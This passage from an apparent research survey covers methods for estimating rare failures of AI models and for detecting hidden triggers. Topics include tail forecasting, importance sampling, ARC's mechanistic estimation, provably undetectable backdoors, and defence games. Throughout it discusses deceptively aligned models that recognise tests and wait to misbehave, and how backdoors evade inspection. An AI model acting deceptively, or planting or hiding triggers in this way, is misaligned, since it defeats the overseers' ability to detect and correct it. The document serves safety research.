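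The forecast estimates how risky the riskiest queries in a deployment will be. The highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is roughly the level that the top 0.1% of queries reach, but a deployment with 100,000 queries will include roughly the top 0.001%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and assume that the tail of the scores has one of these shapes, the Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

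Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another quarter, to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 responses, although the test on 1,000 queries almost certainly contained no bad responses.

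Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes only one run of the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of models, test sizes and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method, which fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time.

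They also sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku in a smaller experiment. The method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce useful instructions more than half the time in 75% of cases. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and tested for power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

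A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction has a wide margin of error, but it's far better than a clean test result alone. The method forecasts the risk from rare inputs by using the randomness of outputs, since even fairly safe queries have some small chance of a bad response.

Extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a sample works only if risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. Take Hilton's example of a model that behaves well until it sees convincing evidence that the year is 2032. The chance of its planned misbehaviour is practically zero on every query before then and practically one afterwards. The ten riskiest queries in a sample of 900 would show how the model fails for other reasons, so a line fitted to them wouldn't predict the planned misbehaviour.

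Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They point out that adversaries adapt their queries to the model and that users put models to new uses, but they leave such shifts for later work. The method therefore cannot forecast failures that depend on a condition absent from the test distribution.

### Sampling where the failures are

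If failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling, a tester can use *importance sampling*, which means sampling where failures are likely and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose the tester wants to know what share of all applications are leap-day applications that the bank's classifier gets wrong. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would contain 0.65 such errors on average, and most likely none.

The tester instead draws 1,000 applications of which half are from leap days, and finds 475 errors on those 500. Leap-day applications make up 1/2 of this sample but only 1/1,461 of the real distribution, so each error should count as 2/1,461, or about 0.00137, of an error. The estimate is

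475 × 0.00137 / 1,000 ≈ 0.00065,

which is correct, since 95% of 1/1,461 is 0.00065. In general, the tester draws each input x from a new distribution and multiplies the result by the ratio of x's real probability to its probability in the new distribution.

The method is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates average out to the right answer over many runs, provided the new distribution can produce every input that fails. But a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the tester doesn't suspect leap days and uses a distribution that produces them once in 100,000 applications. In 99% of runs, the sample of 1,000 will contain no leap days, and the estimate will be zero. In most of the other runs, a single error will be counted about 68 times, making the estimate 6.8%, roughly 100 times too high.

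Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful responses to a fixed query. They sample responses from a copy of the model altered to make harmful responses more likely. To alter the copy, they find the difference between the model's average activations on safe and on unsafe examples, and add some of this difference to the copy's activations. They then weight each harmful response by how probable it is under the original model. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

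Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which their comparison with 10,000 ordinary responses can't confirm. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to identify harmful responses. Above all, the fixed query must be able to produce the harm. Steering reveals what the model might say in answer to a question about today, and reweighting then corrects the estimate to reflect the original model's behaviour on that same question, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave on a question from 2032.

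The best controlled comparison for rare inputs is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2025. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular *token*, the word or fragment of a word that the model produces in one step. The models always give their most likely output, so an output is rare only when the inputs that produce it are rare.

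Wu and Hilton tested estimators on language models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimator the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would usually miss such a token in that many runs.

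Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. One changes the probability of each input token separately, depending on how much that token tends to raise the model's score for the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The remaining two estimate the probability without searching for an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would be zero.

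The last estimator splits the activations from each run into two parts that are uncorrelated across runs. It combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counts how many of the combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 real runs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so the estimate can be positive even if the target never appeared in a real run.

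Both importance sampling methods did better than the recombination method, which beat the bell curve, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, separate token changes worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. The ranking disappointed ARC, which was more interested in the recombination method. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have widened importance sampling's lead.

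Importance sampling works better only when a search can find the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard 256-bit scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who knows what the model computes can treat the code as random and estimate the probability of the chosen code as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

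The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's rule was undefined for estimates of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer wouldn't have these probabilities, and propose a score that handles zeros. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. For catastrophic failures, underestimates are much worse than false alarms, so a method that tends to overestimate has an advantage.

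Parulekar and Liu's own method uses *splitting*, which expresses one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of samples pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass a higher one, and so on through six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the algorithm discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations rather than text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could still do better.

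Splitting can also work when testers can only query a model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They always used the model's most likely response, so here too the rare event is an input. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could find severe cases and estimate their probability with as few as 200 queries.

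The probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, which a formula generates from random numbers using another model's vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary changes the probabilities, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic conversations but is less precise when failures are very rare.

Splitting, like forecasting from elicitation probabilities, needs a measure that rises as inputs get closer to the failure. Response length is one such measure, but for many triggers the model's outputs provide none. The loan classifier's scores don't show that 29 March is closer to the trigger than 3 May, but the faulty unit's internal total, z, rises from −1.5 on 3 May to −0.5 on 29 March. A tester who can see z can therefore use it to guide splitting toward the failure, even on files without a leap day.

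### Estimating a failure rate without a failure

An inspector who sees from the weights that the faulty unit needs both a 29th and a February can go further and estimate how often it will fire. In the files from 2021 to 2023, 33 of the 1,095 days were the 29th of a month and 84 were in February. If applications arrive evenly and the two properties are independent, the estimate is

33/1,095 × 84/1,095 ≈ 0.0023,

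or about one application in 430. No application in the files has both properties, and a sampling-based estimate would be zero. The inspector's estimate is too high, because the true rate over four years is one in 1,461, but it reveals that the classifier has a fault and roughly how often it matters.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an output that is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a single catastrophe by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. ARC hopes to make similar estimates for large networks, but it doesn't expect a person to understand their structure this well. Instead, an algorithm would produce the estimate from a formal explanation, which might be as large and unreadable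 as the network itself.

Rough estimates of how often a model would act catastrophically on training inputs may be good enough to catch deceptive alignment. As the Alignment Research Center argues in its work on tail risk, a deceptive model will occasionally mistake training for deployment, however well it tells them apart. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model almost never takes one by accident. Even a model that makes this mistake once in a trillion inputs would therefore cause catastrophes on training inputs much more often than a harmless model. The training distribution is thus informative in principle, even when every practical test on it finds no failures.

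ARC requires its estimates to be *mechanistic*, but has no formal definition of the term. Informally, an algorithm must never assume that behaviour it hasn't observed resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a function takes strings of n bits, the available explanation suggests that its average output is zero, and the algorithm checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. An ordinary sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and still uses an average of zero for the rest. If the function does always return 1, ARC expects that some short explanation of this exists, and the algorithm should need that explanation before it changes its estimate.

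A developer who sees 10,000 good outputs can conclude that most outputs on fresh inputs from the same distribution will be good too, since random samples are usually representative. That conclusion isn't justified if the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

ARC made its goal precise in 2025 with the *matching sampling principle*, which Hilton describes as a conjecture that a mechanistic algorithm can estimate anything that sampling can, at least as well. Suppose the aim is to estimate a network's average output. Averaging the outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of

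ε² × the variance of the output.

According to the principle, every network has an explanation, about as large as the network or smaller, that lets a mechanistic algorithm achieve the same error as sampling in about the same time. To prevent cheating by writing the average into the explanation, ARC requires the algorithm to answer a whole family of questions about the network and to match sampling on average across them.

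An algorithm that only matched sampling wouldn't help with rare failures. ARC expects that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, just as it would in the example of the three conditions. There also has to be a way to find the explanation. In the version of the principle closest to practice, a second algorithm builds the explanation as the network trains, using a similar amount of compute to training.

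By May 2026 the approach was working on untrained networks. ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm for randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers. Without running the network, the algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates approximate means, variances and more complex correlations for each layer in turn. In theory, it is more efficient than sampling on any sufficiently wide network of a given depth. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), gives the proofs.

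On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised the code. The results on rare events matter more here. Sampling with N inputs can't measure probabilities far below 1/N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. With the arithmetic needed for a million samples, that would mean estimating the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million inputs.

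None of this applies yet to trained networks. In a random network, the activations are close to a bell curve, and the largest departures from it are simple. Training can make particular complex departures important, and the current algorithms don't track them. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which departures to track and to update this advice at each training step. It has made partial progress on two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained.

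### Correlations in the world

A former ARC researcher has raised several objections to this programme. The clearest concerns the assumption of independence. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in two out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in (2/10,000)³ of prompts, or eight in a trillion. But someone who writes unkind prompts may be more likely to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occur together, the true rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

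Examining the model's internals may not show which rate is correct, because the correlation depends on the people who write the prompts. Similarly, the leap-day estimate was more than three times too high because February has a 29th only in leap years, and the classifier's weights don't contain that fact about the calendar.

ARC's original answer was that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned how often unkindness and untruth go together, that should be somewhere in its weights, and if it hasn't, it can't be exploiting the correlation. The critic finds this reasonable but thinks it gives up on ordinary failures, since a model probably hasn't learned how often some odd prompt will make it fail. It also isn't clear what it means for a model to know something in this sense. A scheming model may well estimate when its opportunity will come, but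 it would do so while planning on particular inputs. Extracting that estimate would be the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and modelling distributions doesn't obviously help with that.

In a 2026 overview, one of ARC's researchers answers the point about correlations differently. No one can deduce from a network how many people want help with homework and how many want advice about relationships, so ARC is willing to measure such things by sampling. It is more suspicious of the model, because gradient descent has optimised the weights to look good, and possibly to deceive, whereas nothing has optimised the world's data in that way. ARC plans to learn the distribution of inputs from samples and then calculate mechanistically what the model does on it.

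This is a good answer for common properties and for correlations that show up in a reasonable amount of data. It also reduces the computation needed for sampling, because counting unkind and untrue prompts in old records doesn't require running the model. But if the three properties have never occurred together in the records, the rate still depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution, much as it does for Jones and colleagues. Records of past prompts also can't be used to determine how often a new condition will arise. According to the overview, ARC has spent very little time on real data and doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and pass it to an estimator.

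The critic worries most that good estimates may be impossible to get. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random words and wants to estimate the probability that its reply is at least 100 words long and ends with a threat to kill the user. The reply could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that adding up their probabilities looks hopeless. If the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

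ARC might not need the true probability if it uses the estimate only as the judge in relaxed adversarial training, where the adversary would propose whole distributions of inputs. The critic finds this use more promising but shares the worry about training against a flawed judge. The critic also doubts that anyone can describe realistic distributions for failures they can't give an example of. For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, any distribution written in advance would give it so little probability that even a perfect estimate would be too small to affect training.

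Some of these objections predate ARC's recent results. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a related critique, someone who has since rejoined ARC says they have much clearer answers to most of the critique's questions in 2026 than they did in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its programme as two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there's a significant chance this will be clear within six to twelve months.

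## What has been proved about detecting hidden conditions

If two models give the same output on every input that the training distribution can produce, no number of behavioural tests drawn from that distribution can tell them apart. A tester's verdict depends only on the inputs and outputs, and the two models' outputs are identical on any inputs the tester draws, so the tester reaches each possible verdict equally often for both. The same holds for language models that choose words at random, as long as the two models' probabilities match for every response to each of those inputs.

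But this argument covers only a model's outputs on inputs from the training distribution. The bank's loan classifier with the faulty leap-day unit and the same classifier without it agree on every application from 2021 to 2023. A tester can still tell them apart by entering 29 February as the date. An inspector who examines their internals finds the extra unit, whose total varies even on ordinary applications. The argument therefore rules out behavioural tests on training inputs, but not internal inspection on the same inputs.

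### Models that recognise the test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers models that can pick up clues about whether someone is testing them. It proves that if two hypotheses about such a model's goals predict the same behaviour in every interaction the evaluator can observe, and different behaviour elsewhere, then no behavioural test limited to those interactions can show which hypothesis is true.

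This adds very little to the elementary fact. The theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists, which is nearly the whole conclusion, and the proof only has to show that each observable interaction has the same probability under both. The clues aren't essential, since the theorem also applies to the leap-day classifier, which involves no notion of a test. Santos-Grueiro accurately calls the theorem a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result.

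In another example from the same paper, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has guardrails, but in deployment only half of the bridges do. One agent needs the guardrails to find its way and makes mistakes without them. Another treats them as a sign that it is being tested, and takes a risky shortcut through the lava when they are missing. Both agents pass the test, so it can't distinguish Christiano's benign failures from his malign ones either.

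Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that goes further than the elementary fact. Let I be the information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in deployment, and let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. If the two settings are equally likely, then

V ≤ √(2 × I).

Suppose the best possible guess from the model's observations would be right 55% of the time. The information I can then be about 0.005 nats (a perfect clue carries 0.69), so V is at most 0.1. A model that never misbehaves in the test can therefore misbehave on at most 10% of inputs in deployment. Making tests more realistic limits frequent misbehaviour but does much less about rare catastrophes. To bring V down to one in a million, the information I would have to be no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats, and even the best guess could be right only about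 50.00005% of the time.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that two models can have different weights, yet no feasible inspection can reveal which one is faulty. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plans to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves their loans.

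Their most general result applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can then add a backdoor such that no efficient tester can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Unlike in the elementary fact, the tester may choose any inputs, including ones far outside the training distribution. Further training by gradient descent might not remove the backdoor.

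That result is about testers who see only outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second result for inspectors who have all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It applies to two simple learning methods that draw some of the weights at random and train only the rest. If the company runs either method faithfully on the correct data and tampers only with the random draws, no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one. The proof assumes, for one method, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard and, for the other, that it is hard to find a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network.

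This result shows that full access to a model's weights isn't enough in general to detect a hidden condition. It doesn't show that ordinary training of a deep network could hide a failure so well. It also doesn't contradict Christiano's argument about gradient descent, because the backdoor is in weights that gradient descent never shaped.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The bank adds random noise to many copies of each application and uses the classifier's typical answer. This can cancel the effect of secretly changing a few digits, but only if the bank knows how large the secret changes can be. A company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that works despite it.

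### A game with a random trigger

Someone who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor might still be able to detect when an input triggers it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker must choose functions with yes-or-no outputs from a class that both players know.

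1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws one input x\* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\*. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f\* and the trigger. The defender has to say which.

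The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw more random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the game is symmetrical. An attacker who could choose x\* could take any two functions that rarely disagree, pick an input where they differ, and call either function the original. It would be impossible to tell from the functions alone which one the attacker had called the original.

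It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger, x\*. Suppose each function in the class answers yes on exactly one input. An attacker who saw x\* first could choose an f that answers yes on x\* and an f\* that answers yes on some other random input, removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f\*, the input given with it would be unrelated to the one on which the function answers yes, so the defender could only guess.

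### When an unlimited defender wins

How well the defender can do depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. For example, classifiers that approve an application if income is above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to one applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center.

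Christiano and colleagues proved that, if d is the VC dimension, a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

1 − (a constant) × d × ε,

or one half if that is larger, and that no defender can do better except for the size of the constant. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, and otherwise can't be sure of winning.

When ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can defeat the defender by using random answers. The attacker finds d inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers, makes them equally likely, and gives each a random answer. The attacker then inserts the backdoor by flipping the answer on the trigger. The result is still a random combination, and the defender cannot infer the trigger's original answer from the other inputs.

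When ε is small, the defender can win by retraining. The defender labels random inputs with the given function and trains a new copy on them, repeating this many times with fresh inputs. The defender then flags the suspicious input if most of the copies disagree with the original function's answer on it.

Suppose the bank's files run from 2020 to 2023 and the class of classifiers has a VC dimension of 10. A randomly drawn application is dated 29 February 2020, and the attacker reverses the classifier's answer on every application from that day. If applications arrive evenly, ε is 1/1,461. The bank trains each copy on 292 random applications. The chance that these include one from the trigger day is at most 20% (292/1,461), so about four copies in five learn only from correct answers. With the best known method, such a copy errs on a random application at most 3.4% of the time (10/293). If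 the classifier refuses a leap-day applicant and most of 2,000 copies would approve, the bank has found the trigger. Here the proof guarantees that the bank wins the game about 90% of the time.

The samples can be too large or too small. With 10,000 applications per copy, nearly every copy would train on an application from the trigger day and learn the fault. With 20, the copies would be too inaccurate for their votes to be useful. If the failure affected only one application in 100,000, the bank could train each copy on 20,000 applications and win more than 99.8% of the time.

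The proof depends on the trigger being random. A copy's low error rate is an average over random inputs, so it applies to the trigger only because the trigger was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed the original function. If an attacker could choose an input on which nearly every retrained copy makes the same error, the vote would be useless.

Instead of retraining, the defender can average over all functions in the class, giving much more weight to those that rarely disagree with the function they were given. Because f and f\* are so similar, this average is nearly the same whichever one the defender has. The guarantee is only slightly weaker than the vote's.

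### Would training remove the more frequent failures?

The result looks encouraging for detecting deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε is probably small enough for the defender to win, because training would already have removed more frequent failures. The argument assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of weights. A network with a billion weights would then train on billions of examples, and gradient descent should correct any failure that occurs hundreds of times among them, provided training penalises it.

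This is a quantitative version of the exposure reading. It makes exposure likely for failures that occur with probability well above 1/d, but implies nothing about rarer ones.

The proof also leaves a gap. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, its constants guarantee a 99% chance of winning only if the failure affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. Failures between that rate and one in a billion fall outside the guarantee but may still be too rare for training to remove. The gap may be smaller in practice, because VC theory is known to overestimate how many examples neural networks need. If they learn from fewer, a defence based on learning improves too.

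The Alignment Research Center has a more basic doubt about its own defence. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than being drawn at random. The retrained copies may also be deceptive, since they come from the same sort of process as the first model. If gradient descent reliably produces planners that wait for 2032, then 2,000 retrained planners may all vote for the same behaviour that year.

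Other ways of finding a more "normal" function near the given one also help only if the deceptive model is the abnormal one. A main worry about deceptive alignment is that training may favour it because planning towards a goal is a general and powerful strategy. If so, a search for the most normal nearby function could find another deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues consider averaging over similar functions somewhat more promising than retraining, but still subject to this problem.

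The game therefore models an attacker better than it models training. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that an unconstrained adversary always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

### Defenders with limited time

The best-known prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can retrain with that algorithm instead, which makes the defense efficient.

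No efficient defence is possible for functions as general as ordinary computer programs if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning that an efficient algorithm can scramble programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

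The attacker starts with a scrambled program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking answer for each input. To make the backdoored version, the attacker removes only the information about the trigger from the key, writes in the opposite answer for that input, and scrambles the result. A defender with unlimited time could still detect the backdoor by retraining, but an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than a coin toss, even with the complete program and the trigger in hand.

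Gradient descent is unlikely to produce such a program. It may still produce something obfuscated in a looser sense, since people don't understand most of what happens inside a trained network. But developers can observe the whole training process, which gives them information the defender in the game lacks. A defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger.

### A defence that looks at the mechanism

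Decision trees allow a defence that involves no learning. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each result determines the next test, until it reaches an end point (a leaf) with the final answer. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and raises the alarm if it took unusually many tests to reach a leaf.

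Suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves and ε is one in a trillion. A leaf that lies k questions deep receives one input in 2ᵏ. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least one in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. They may disagree on only one input in a trillion, so a + b must be at least 40. The chance that a random input reaches depth 20 in the original tree is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so a is almost certainly below 20 and b is then above 20. An alarm that goes off when an input reaches depth 20 in the backdoored tree will therefore catch the trigger at least 99.9% of the time and go off on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

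Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it depends on how the function arrives at its answer. They think this kind of defence is more likely to carry over to deceptive alignment. If a detector could recognise the mechanism by which a model concludes that training is over, it wouldn't matter whether the trigger was random. But the detector for trees operates only when the trigger arrives. It could protect a model in use, but it doesn't do what Christiano hoped for in 2018, which was to clear a model in advance by examining it on training inputs.

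Unusual activity isn't always easy to see. Suppose an application consists of 40 yes-or-no fields, and the correct rule is to approve it if fields 39 and 40 are both "yes". A faulty rule also approves it if fields 1 to 39 are all "yes" and field 40 is "no". If all applications are equally likely, the two rules disagree on about one in a trillion. If the faulty rule is written in the obvious way, one part checks whether the first 39 fields are all "yes", and that part is almost never active. But Thomas Read found a way to write the same rule as a chain of simple steps in which each step receives every possible combination of its inputs on at least one in eight applications.

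In Read's example, every step in the chain runs constantly on ordinary inputs, as the machinery reading requires, but an inspector who looks at the steps one by one sees nothing rare because the fault lies in how they combine. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, but they have no general method for doing so.

### Triggers that come in through the data

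Most of these impossibility results give the attacker powers that ordinary training data don't provide, such as writing the function directly or choosing its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that these powers matter. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, and those labels show which inputs are triggers but contain no other information about the rule that determines them. A training procedure that installs the rule from those examples is a method for learning it, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training can't install it.

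Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one backdoor, the trigger was a large number in a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other backdoor, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of the training examples, but both sides' models did no better than chance on new inputs.

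This resembles Christiano's argument about gradient descent, since in both cases training can't give a model an ability that can't be learned through training. But Kaneko's result concerns triggers that were in the training data, and the defender needs a representative set of them. The defender is given the trigger in the game, but in practice finding triggers is the main problem. Kaneko tried an existing search method on triggers that required several strings of text to appear together. The method worked well for one or two strings. For three to eight, the number of examples needed typically rose about threefold, and with ten, most runs failed.

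Finding an unusual rule in a model doesn't settle whether it is a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on the altered collection tended to label pictures containing hats as cats. The altered pictures were still correctly labelled, so a defender would have had no obvious reason to remove them.

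Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet data answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to pictures from another dataset made models more likely to answer "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set contains one more such example. In one demonstration, they put a small red square on 1% of the pictures in a training set, gave these pictures the same wrong label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set to measure the effect. Their detection algorithm removes the examples that support the strongest feature, and it worked against various standard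 attacks. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the algorithm may remove the examples that support that feature instead, but an attacker could have exploited it anyway.

With a complete list of the conditions under which a model changes its behaviour, someone would still have to decide what the model should do in each case before they could identify its faults. A bank, for example, might have good reasons to treat leap-day applications differently.

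### Guarantees for a new distribution

A developer who has inputs from the new condition, even without the correct answers, can sometimes prove that a model will work there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known bound of this kind. With high probability, every classifier in a class satisfies

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ.

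The *divergence* measures how much a change of distribution could matter to this class. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs. Calculating it requires samples of the old and new inputs, but not their correct answers.

Comparing two classifiers can expose the fault in the example of the bank that takes over a rival. A classifier that uses account histories and one that uses debts agree on the old files but often disagree on the rival's customers. The bank can detect this disagreement from the rival's applications alone, before anyone knows who will repay.

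The *sampling term* allows for the finite samples. With m unlabelled inputs of each kind, a VC dimension of d and a permitted failure probability of δ, it is

4 × √((2d × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

For a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.20 with 100,000 inputs of each kind and 0.07 with a million. Even for this very simple class, a million inputs of each kind aren't enough to certify an error rate below 7%.

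The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the class can achieve on the old and new inputs together. If no classifier in the class does well on both, training on the old inputs can't be expected to produce one that does well on the new inputs. Unlabelled inputs don't reveal *λ*, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually requires at least some correct answers from the new condition.

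The bound is useless for the leap-day fault. If the class contains both a sound classifier and one that reverses its answers on 29 February, the two agree on every file from 2021 to 2023 but disagree on all the new applications. The divergence is therefore 2, its largest possible value, so the bound allows an error of 100%. This is the elementary fact in another form. The bound cannot rule out hidden conditions in a class flexible enough to contain them, and large neural networks are extremely flexible.

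The divergence is also hard to compute, because it involves searching over all pairs of classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If that classifier does badly, the old and new inputs are similar in the ways it can detect.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids this search by letting the learner raise an alarm instead of returning a classifier. The learner receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled inputs from the new condition. Any classifier it returns must, with high probability, have low error on the new inputs. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the learner must usually return a classifier. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the new distribution, so it holds even if an adversary chose that distribution.

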